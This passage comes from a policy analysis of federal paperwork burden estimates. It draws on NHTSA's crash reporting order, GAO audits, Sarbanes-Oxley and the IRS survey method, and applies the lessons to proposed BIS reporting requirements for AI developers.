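OMB approved the 31,319 hours in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA then amended the order in April 2025 and re-estimated the burden for the next renewal. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the new total of 19,208 hours as a substantial reduction, which it is. But the 39% fall is the net result of two much larger changes:

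| | June 2021 | December 2021 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports and updates a year | 7,219 | 1,575 | 9,574 |
| Average hours for each | 1.5 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Hours spent on them | 10,819 | 26,155 | 19,206 |
| Screening, set-up and "nothing to report" forms | 1,720 | 5,164 | 2 |

The expected number of reports rose sixfold between NHTSA's last two estimates. Reports of self-driving crashes account for much of the increase, rising from about 350 a year to 5,425. NHTSA also cut its estimate of the average time per report by 88%. If it had kept the hours it used in December 2021 for each type of report, the new total would have been about 150,000 hours.

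NHTSA had some good reasons to reduce the hours. The amended order requires fewer details, most companies have years of practice, and staff no longer have to work weekends to meet a one-day deadline. When commenters questioned the estimate, NHTSA replied that some reports are complex but many are straightforward, and that its figure is an industry average.

These reasons probably don't explain the whole reduction. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) cuts the estimate of a lawyer's time on a typical driver-assistance report from six hours to 20 minutes, but leaves the estimate of the time NHTSA's own analysts need to read each crash report unchanged, at 15 minutes for three-quarters of the reports and two hours for the rest. A shorter form should save the analysts some time too. The more likely explanation is that NHTSA stopped believing the commenters' figures,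 which it had suspected from the start were high.

Two hours is also what NHTSA guessed for a first report in June 2021, before it had received any. The agency mentions "information received from reporting entities" as one basis for the new estimate, but it does not publish that information or any measurement of how long companies take. After five years of filings, the agency has an excellent count of the reports, but outsiders have very little new evidence about the hours they take.

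NHTSA also dropped the screening category. It says that eliminating some categories of burden saved 5,639 hours a year, which is the sum of three items in the December 2021 estimate: 4,800 hours of screening, 575 hours of supplementary reports and 264 hours of forms with nothing to report. Only the forms with nothing to report have clearly been eliminated. Companies must still look for crashes and file updates, which NHTSA now counts under another heading.

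To exclude the time these companies spend screening for crashes, NHTSA has to demonstrate that screening is a normal part of their business. It may have become one, but NHTSA did not make that argument. NHTSA now expects 43 companies to report driver-assistance crashes, and at the old rate of 20 hours a month they would spend 10,320 hours a year on screening. Adding those hours back would raise the total to 29,528, 6% below the previous estimate.

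This time, comments did not change the burden estimate. After its May notice, NHTSA received 14 comments, including objections to the estimate from the Texas transportation department and the carmakers' association. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in March, repeated every figure, including the 9,574 reports and 19,208 hours. Unlike in 2021, when its only evidence came from companies, NHTSA could cite its experience of reviewing thousands of reports, but reviewing a finished report doesn't reveal how long it took to write.

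The renewal was also late. The law requires an agency to apply at least 60 days before an approval expires, but the three-year approval dated from March 6, 2023, and NHTSA published its first notice on March 4, 2026. By May it was asking for a "reinstatement" instead of an extension, so the approval had apparently lapsed. A company that failed to report a crash during the gap would have had a good argument against a penalty, because the duty to report comes from NHTSA's order and not directly from an act of Congress.

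### Cutting the reports instead of the estimate

Part of the reduction came from changes to the order itself, several of which are relevant to AI reporting. In 2021, the carmakers' association asked for a single five-day report in place of a one-day report and a ten-day update. NHTSA at first agreed only for less serious crashes, because it wanted to be able to send investigators quickly to the others. By 2025 it had found that its follow-up often began several days after a report arrived, and that companies usually contacted it directly about the worst crashes. It then extended the five-day deadline to all serious crashes.

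NHTSA learned this by comparing its deadline with how it used the reports. BIS would have had no such experience when it set its 14-day and seven-day deadlines for corrections and clarifications. It could have gained some in the first year, for example by recording how long it took to read each corrected answer.

The amended order also reduced duplicate reports. Under the old version, a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator might all have had to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. BIS's proposal could have caused similar duplication if a cloud company and the AI developer renting its computers both had to report the same cluster. A similar provision would have removed much of that work without losing any information.

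NHTSA took longer to accept a minimum damage threshold. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2021) records complaints that a scratch in the paint could count as a crash, along with suggestions for a threshold of $250 or $1,000. NHTSA disagreed at the time. The 2025 amendment introduced a $1,000 threshold for minor self-driving crashes because NHTSA had concluded that reports of minor bumps were less likely to lead to an investigation. A company must still report a crash below the threshold if its vehicle was the only one involved or hit something else.

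NHTSA refused to narrow its definition of "notice," which starts the reporting deadline. A company has notice when it receives information from any source, including a news story, even if nobody has checked whether it is true. Several associations objected that a production-line worker who read about a crash while at home could trigger a reporting duty. NHTSA replied that none of them had given a real example, and that verification would delay reports it needed early. The definition was still in force in 2026. The definition probably adds little to the time needed to write a report and much more to the time spent screening, which the latest estimate leaves out.

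Some commenters in 2026 wanted more reporting, including near misses, total miles driven and independent verification. NHTSA declined, partly because of the extra burden. The House bill on AI incidents, by contrast, would make developers report some events that they avoided only by luck. Reports of near misses may be more valuable in AI, where a serious incident could be too harmful to wait for. But near misses are harder to count than collisions, so an agency that required them would be much less confident in its estimate of the number of responses.

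### What NHTSA's method would add to BIS's figure

NHTSA's component tables make errors in its estimates easy to find. In December 2021 it estimated 14 hours for a monthly self-driving report in one place and 13 in another, a difference of 200 hours a year. In 2026 it reported a decrease of 30,220.5 hours, but its old and new totals differ by 12,111. It also planned to state on the form that a report takes about 30 minutes, a quarter of its own estimate. BIS's 5,000-hour estimate can't be checked for similar errors because BIS published nothing to compare it with.

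The two agencies also value time differently. NHTSA uses 75th-percentile wages and adds benefits but no overhead. At NHTSA's 2026 average of $126.29 an hour, BIS's 5,000 hours would cost about $631,000, two and a half times the cost at the federal wage that BIS uses for its industrial surveys.

Even NHTSA's method would understate pay at a leading AI developer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish hourly wages of $115 or more, and the 75th percentile wage for both lawyers and computer systems managers is now at or above that limit. NHTSA used $115 for both occupations. The error may be modest for a carmaker but would be larger for an AI company.

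BIS could easily copy how NHTSA counted set-up hours. NHTSA included all of the training and account set-up in its first estimate, then counted only the set-up hours for companies it expected to add. It did not spread the first-year hours over three years, so readers can see both the initial and the recurring burden. In a rule for 15 AI developers, set-up would probably take a much larger share of the first year's hours than the 8% in NHTSA's first estimate, as it does in the illustrative task list.

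The hours per report are less transferable because a crash report is a standard form about one event, while BIS wanted accounts of training plans, security and test results. The crash order is a much closer model for a rule on AI incidents, such as the one in the House bill or the process the White House task force is designing. If ten developers each reported 20 incidents a year, the burden would be 400 hours at two hours per report and 4,000 hours at 20 hours per report. NHTSA has used both per-report figures for five-day reports on driver-assistance crashes, so an agency with no experience of AI incidents should probably publish a range.

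The number of incidents could be just as uncertain. NHTSA first expected 200 self-driving crashes a year and now expects 27 times as many, although its estimate of the number of companies has stayed at 110. An agency could know exactly which AI developers must report and still badly misestimate the total, particularly if companies start using many more AI agents during a three-year approval.

BIS's burden estimates for export licenses leave out most of the work. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how it reviews applications to export certain AI chips. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more burden hours. If the summary is right, each application would take about 17 minutes. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but not to investigate a customer or check a data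 center's security, which the summary lists among the things to verify. A company that compared the estimate with its own costs would find it far too low, but BIS could reply that it had counted only the application.

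## How accurate burden estimates have proved and who checks them

Agencies seldom measure how long people spend on an information collection, so most evidence on accuracy concerns how they made their estimates. Auditors have found many arithmetic mistakes. It is harder to check whether the hours per response were realistic. One of the few tests comes from corporate accounting, where regulators raised an estimate from about ten hours to 383 before any company had filed the new report. Many companies' costs then rose sharply in the first year.

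### GAO's review of 200 large collections

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review in 2018, *Agencies Could Better Leverage Review Processes and Public Outreach to Improve Burden Estimates*. It covered the four agencies with the most burden hours: the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the departments of Agriculture, Transportation, and Health and Human Services (HHS). GAO selected the 50 largest collections from each agency and examined the two largest more closely. Those eight collections made up about 59% of all federal burden hours. A survey of 15 AI developers would be far too small to be included in such a sample, and small collections may get less scrutiny than these did.

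For six of the eight, agencies took at least one factor in the formula from existing data, such as past counts of food stamp applicants. They had less data on the time per response and often relied on staff judgment. To estimate how long security experts would spend on some tasks under medical privacy rules, HHS asked its own security experts. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, originally estimated that a pharmacist would take five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. It raised this to three minutes after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first.

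OMB requires agencies to put a dollar value on respondents' time, but 76 of the 200 collections had none, including all 50 from the IRS. OMB had approved all 76, so BIS was fairly ordinary in giving no dollar figure for its AI reports. Of the 119 collections in which employees would answer on their employer's behalf, only 35 added benefits to wages when valuing their time. For the food stamp forms, adding benefits at 33% of wages would have raised the cost of state and local employees' time from $356 million to $474 million.

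GAO also found errors that a reader with a calculator could have caught:

| Collection | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country-of-origin food labels (Agriculture) | The agency didn't follow its own assumptions | It gave one cost as both $192.9 million and $358.7 million, when the correct figure was $463.2 million |
| Health insurance eligibility and enrollment (HHS) | Two arithmetic errors | About 12.8 million hours too high |
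| Drug and device companies' payments to doctors (HHS) | An arithmetic error in the second year | $14.4 million too low |
| Truck inspection and repair (Transportation) | The agency left out 30 of the 200 seconds per response | 452,579 hours too low |

Thirty seconds per response added up to so many hours because the collection involves about 54 million responses a year. GAO found these errors by comparing agencies' totals with the assumptions behind them. It didn't time anyone doing the work, so this part of the review wouldn't have caught an inaccurate assumption if the agency's arithmetic was correct.

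### What agencies learn from comments

Public comments are meant to expose inaccurate burden estimates, but agencies receive very few. Of the 200 collections, 161 had their own 60-day notice. Only 35 of those notices drew any comments, and ten drew comments on the burden estimate. Agencies raised their estimates in two of those ten cases and explained them further in five. In the other three, they either didn't respond or promised more consultation next time.

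The larger of the two increases came after a trade association told the Agriculture Department that developing an organic food label and getting it approved took 10 to 60 hours. The department raised its estimate from one hour to ten, but didn't go higher because the association hadn't conducted a formal survey. NHTSA later treated carmakers' figures similarly.

Transportation officials told GAO that they assumed the estimated hours per respondent were right when nobody commented on them. The lack of comments is weak evidence, because a trucking company that spends 20 minutes on a form estimated to take 10 has little reason to write to the government about it and may never see the notice requesting comments.

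People also need something specific to dispute. In nine of the ten cases with comments on burden, the notice gave the number of respondents, the frequency and the time per response, or enough information to calculate them. For 25 of the 200 collections, the public couldn't work out these figures. BIS's AI proposal would probably have been in that group, yet three trade associations disputed its total. A small group of large companies with lawyers and lobbyists is much more likely to notice a burden estimate than millions of people who fill in a form.

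Agencies could also ask people directly about burden hours. The supporting statements for 113 collections described some consultation beyond the published notices, but only six indicated that it covered those hours. Officials often met with industry but waited for someone else to raise the subject.

By early 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 11 recommendations as implemented. HHS was still working on its review process, and Transportation had not shown that it explicitly asked the public about burden hours. Congress had not acted on GAO's suggestion that it more clearly require consultation on every collection.

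These results are stronger evidence that agencies received new instructions than that their estimates improved. For example, OMB satisfied the wage recommendation by helping create the online guide that tells agencies to use loaded wages, but BIS still used an unloaded federal salary in 2022.

### The reviewers inside the agency

Before an agency sends a collection to OIRA, its chief information officer must certify that the collection meets ten standards, such as avoiding duplication and reducing burden as far as practicable. In *New Approach May Be Needed to Reduce Government Burden on Public* (2005), GAO estimated from a random sample of 343 collections that agencies had certified 98% of the 8,211 collections then in force.

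GAO then examined 12 approved collections in depth, three each from the IRS and the departments of Labor, Veterans Affairs, and Housing and Urban Development. Of the 101 certifications involved, the agencies had fully supported 35, partly supported 30, and given no support for 36. To show that its forms didn't duplicate others, the IRS used the same sentence for all three of its collections: "We have attempted to eliminate duplication within the agency wherever possible." According to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Burden Reduction May Require a New Approach* (2005), the files contained no sign that a reviewer had questioned this.

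The files generally contained burden estimates, but none explained how the agency had made sure the collection was the least burdensome way to get the information. Officials said OMB's instructions didn't explicitly call for this.

OMB objected that GAO had given no example of a collection that was useless or needlessly burdensome because its support was missing. The criticism is fair, since GAO tested whether agencies followed the procedure, not whether their estimates were accurate. But the reviews didn't reduce the burden of any of the 12 collections, and the Labor Department reported the same result for 175 proposed collections over nearly two years.

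Reviewers told GAO that management gave their work low priority and few resources, and that they often knew too little about a program to push its staff for better justifications. That lack of knowledge would be a serious problem for AI reports, because a reviewer can check that 15 companies filing four reports each will produce 60 without knowing whether a company needs eight hours or 80 to explain its red-team results.

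### What OIRA checks

An OIRA desk officer then reviews the request. Officers are supposed to check that the calculations are accurate and consistent and that the estimate is reasonable, and they can ask for changes before approving the request. Each officer manages their own reviews. In 2005, agencies were submitting about 3,000 collections a year, or about 12 every working day. OIRA missed all four errors in the table above.

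OMB's involvement can also coincide with a worse estimate. The supporting statement for the health insurance collection originally gave 30,708 hours. HHS officials told GAO that the program office revised the figure after OMB advised it directly, without informing the department's reviewers. The government's public website then listed 12,845,827 hours, about 418 times as many. HHS later said that two arithmetic errors had caused an overestimate almost exactly equal to the difference between the two figures. OMB may not have caused the errors, but neither it nor HHS's reviewers stopped the estimate from being published.

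The two GAO reviews show that OIRA often approved requests with obvious gaps in the burden section, so a company that disagrees with an estimate shouldn't rely on OIRA to find the problem on its own. GAO's 2005 study can't supply a refusal rate, because it sampled only approved collections. The number of refusals would be a poor measure of OIRA's influence anyway, since its officers can get an agency to change a request before they decide on it.

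Some collections begin without OMB approval or continue after it has expired. OMB counted 97 such violations in fiscal 2005, according to GAO's *Increase in Estimated Burden Hours Highlights Need for New Approach* (2006).

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to report every year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. An outside auditor must then attest to the managers' assessment. The company has to examine complicated internal systems and explain them to outsiders, as an AI developer does when it describes its security.

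The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had to write the rules and estimate the burden. In its proposal, the SEC (2002) estimated five hours to evaluate the controls for each quarterly or annual report, and another five to write the annual control report. It reasoned that companies were already evaluating a similar set of controls under another rule. The SEC wrote, "We do not have any data to support this estimate," but it considered the five hours for each evaluation conservative.

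Eight commenters told the SEC that its figures were much too low. Most didn't provide numbers, but the chipmaker Intel said that, in its experience, the estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100. The SEC spoke with several of the commenters and then published a new estimate in the final rule:

| | Proposal, October 2002 | Final rule, June 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for each annual report | 10.5 | 383 |
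| Hours for each quarterly report | 5 | 5 |
| Hours a year, with three quarterly reports | 25.5 | 398 |
| Auditor's work on the attestation | Left out | Left out |

The annual figure rose more than 36-fold, but Intel's estimate was higher still, at 100 times the original 25.5 hours, or 2,550 hours. SEC (2003) acknowledged receiving estimates of thousands of hours for some large companies. It also reduced the work required, so that managers would no longer have to evaluate all of their controls every quarter, only significant changes to them.

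The 383 hours are an average over three years. The SEC assumed that the work in each of the second and third years would be 75% less than in the first. If the first year takes *x* hours:

(*x* + 0.25*x* + 0.25*x*) ÷ 3 = 383, so *x* = 766

Under the SEC's assumptions, an average company would spend 766 hours on its first annual report and about 192 on each of the next two. A company that budgeted the three-year average of 383 hours for the first year would have planned for half the time the SEC expected.

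The SEC estimated an annual cost of $91,000 for each of 13,632 companies, or $1.24 billion in total. SEC's *Report to Congress and the General Accounting Office* (2003) divides the $91,000 into 278 hours of staff time, worth about $55,600, and about $35,300 in fees to outside professionals. The SEC valued staff time at $200 an hour, nearly four times the federal wage that BIS used 19 years later.

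### What section 404 cost in practice

The SEC held roundtables in 2005 and 2006 on companies' experience with the requirement. In December 2006, it referred to a "significant cost spike" that many larger companies had experienced in their first year. It again postponed the requirement for smaller companies, which had originally been due to start with fiscal years ending in April 2005. They now had until December 2007 for the managers' report and December 2008 for the auditor's.

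The most obvious omission from the SEC's estimate was the work behind the auditor's attestation. The SEC counted half an hour for filing the attestation and nothing for the audit, because the act itself required the attestation and a separate board would set the standards for it. That is defensible, since PRA estimates cover the burden an agency adds. But many commenters had warned that the cost might be substantial, and companies had to pay their auditors no matter who imposed the requirement.

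The auditors' fees probably don't explain the whole spike. The SEC later invited all companies with section 404 experience to complete a voluntary web survey (SEC, 2008), which financial executives answered in December 2008 and January 2009. From their answers, SEC (2009) concluded that most of the cost came from companies' own work, not auditors' fees. Larger companies spent more in total, but smaller ones spent more relative to their assets. The survey's obvious weakness is that companies with the worst experiences may have been the most willing to answer. Still, the finding suggests that companies' own staff time mattered at least as much as the missing audit fees.

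The SEC called part of that work "deferred maintenance." For decades, the law had required companies to keep adequate accounting controls, but many had to document and repair theirs before they could report on them. If an agency assumes that everyone already complies with the older law, its estimate will leave out this catch-up work.

Early costs may also make the SEC's $91,000 estimate look worse than it was, because larger companies had to comply first and the SEC had always expected them to spend far more than the average. The estimate is a three-year average for public companies of every size, so it isn't directly comparable to those companies' first-year costs. The original estimate of 10.5 hours is much harder to defend, since even the SEC's own revision implied that it was too low by a factor of 36.

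### Estimates that were too high

Agencies also overestimate burden. Besides HHS's extra 12.8 million hours, the Agriculture Department overestimated the burden of its food labels by 171,444 hours because it used the wrong number of respondents, though it underestimated the labels' cost. NHTSA's 2021 estimate of the hours per crash report may also have been too high.

Revisions to burden estimates can be large enough to change the government-wide trend. The reported total fell by 128 million hours in fiscal 2004, even though the government increased the amount of paperwork it required. According to GAO, agencies' re-estimates and changes in the number of people responding lowered the total by 156 million hours, while new laws and other government decisions added a net 28.5 million.

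### The IRS survey

The IRS has the best-supported method. Each year it asks a representative sample of individuals and businesses that have filed tax returns how much time and money they spent. Its Taxpayer Burden Model combines the answers with data from tax records to estimate the burden for everyone else. The IRS also uses the model to forecast how changes in law, regulations or technology will affect the total.

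This method improves on staff judgment because the people who did the work report how long it took, and the IRS can see how the time varies between, for example, a person with one job and a person with a business and three rental properties. It also includes what taxpayers spend on accountants and tax software, which the IRS's older model couldn't count properly. But taxpayers may misremember their hours, so the model still relies on estimates. In 2018, the IRS used it for only its two largest collections and kept the older model for all the others.

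OMB expected the IRS's switch to the new model to add 250 million hours to the reported burden in fiscal 2006, about 4% of the agency's total two years earlier, even though no one would spend more time on taxes. An agency that improves its method can therefore appear to have increased its paperwork burden, which gives officials a reason to keep an old estimate.

### Burden hours as research data

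Some economists use burden hours as data. Joseph Kalmenovitz, for example, has used them to study regulatory intensity, or how heavily regulation falls on different companies. Burden hours are useful for this because the PRA makes agencies estimate the burden of nearly every federal reporting requirement in the same unit.

A researcher can compare thousands of collections even if individual estimates are wrong. If some are too high and others too low for unrelated reasons, many of the errors cancel out. If every estimate were half the true figure, comparisons between industries would still work. But if agencies underestimate complicated reports more than simple ones, industries with complicated reports will look less regulated than they are. A revised estimate can also look like a change in the law unless the researcher separates the two.

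Useful results from such research therefore wouldn't show that any particular estimate is accurate. GAO said in 2005 that it was "unclear" how closely burden hours reflect real burden, but that they are the best indicators available. That supports using them cautiously in large comparisons, but provides little support for a figure of 5,000 hours for a single new rule.

### Applying the evidence to 15 companies

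An error about one company is much easier to see when there are only 15 respondents. If an agency underestimates one company's work by 2,000 hours, the average across the 13,632 companies in the SEC's estimate is off by about nine minutes, which nobody would notice. The average across 15 AI developers would be off by 133 hours, or 40% of the 333-hour average implied by BIS's estimate. The company would also know that the estimate was wrong and could tell the agency why.

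Government reviewers, however, have less reason to check a small total. In 2018 GAO found that HHS had published two figures for its medical privacy rules that differed by 9,006 hours. The difference is nearly twice BIS's total estimate for AI developers, but only 0.001% of the hours for the privacy rules. An error that would be trivial in most of the collections GAO examined could make the AI estimate meaningless.

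The SEC's experience with first-year costs probably applies to AI reporting too. If BIS's 333 hours were a three-year average and the work fell as the SEC assumed, each company would spend about 667 hours in the first year and 167 in each later year. The drop might be smaller for AI reporting, because BIS could have changed its questions every quarter, while a company's controls over its accounts change slowly. A developer with poor records of its training runs or security would also have neglected work to catch up on, especially if it had grown quickly.

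If a rule required outside evaluations of AI models and the agency left the evaluators' fees out of its estimate because Congress had required the evaluations directly, the agency would repeat the SEC's omission of auditors' fees. BIS's proposal didn't require companies to hire evaluators, so this isn't a reason to think its 5,000-hour estimate was too low.

An agency could copy the IRS's survey cheaply because it could ask all 15 companies for their hours by task and type of employee, without needing a sample or a statistical model. The answers would be harder to trust, though, because one developer that exaggerated could raise a 15-company average considerably, while one taxpayer has almost no effect on the IRS's estimate. The agency could reduce this problem by asking for time records kept during the work instead of later estimates, and by questioning any company whose hours were far above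 those of similar developers.
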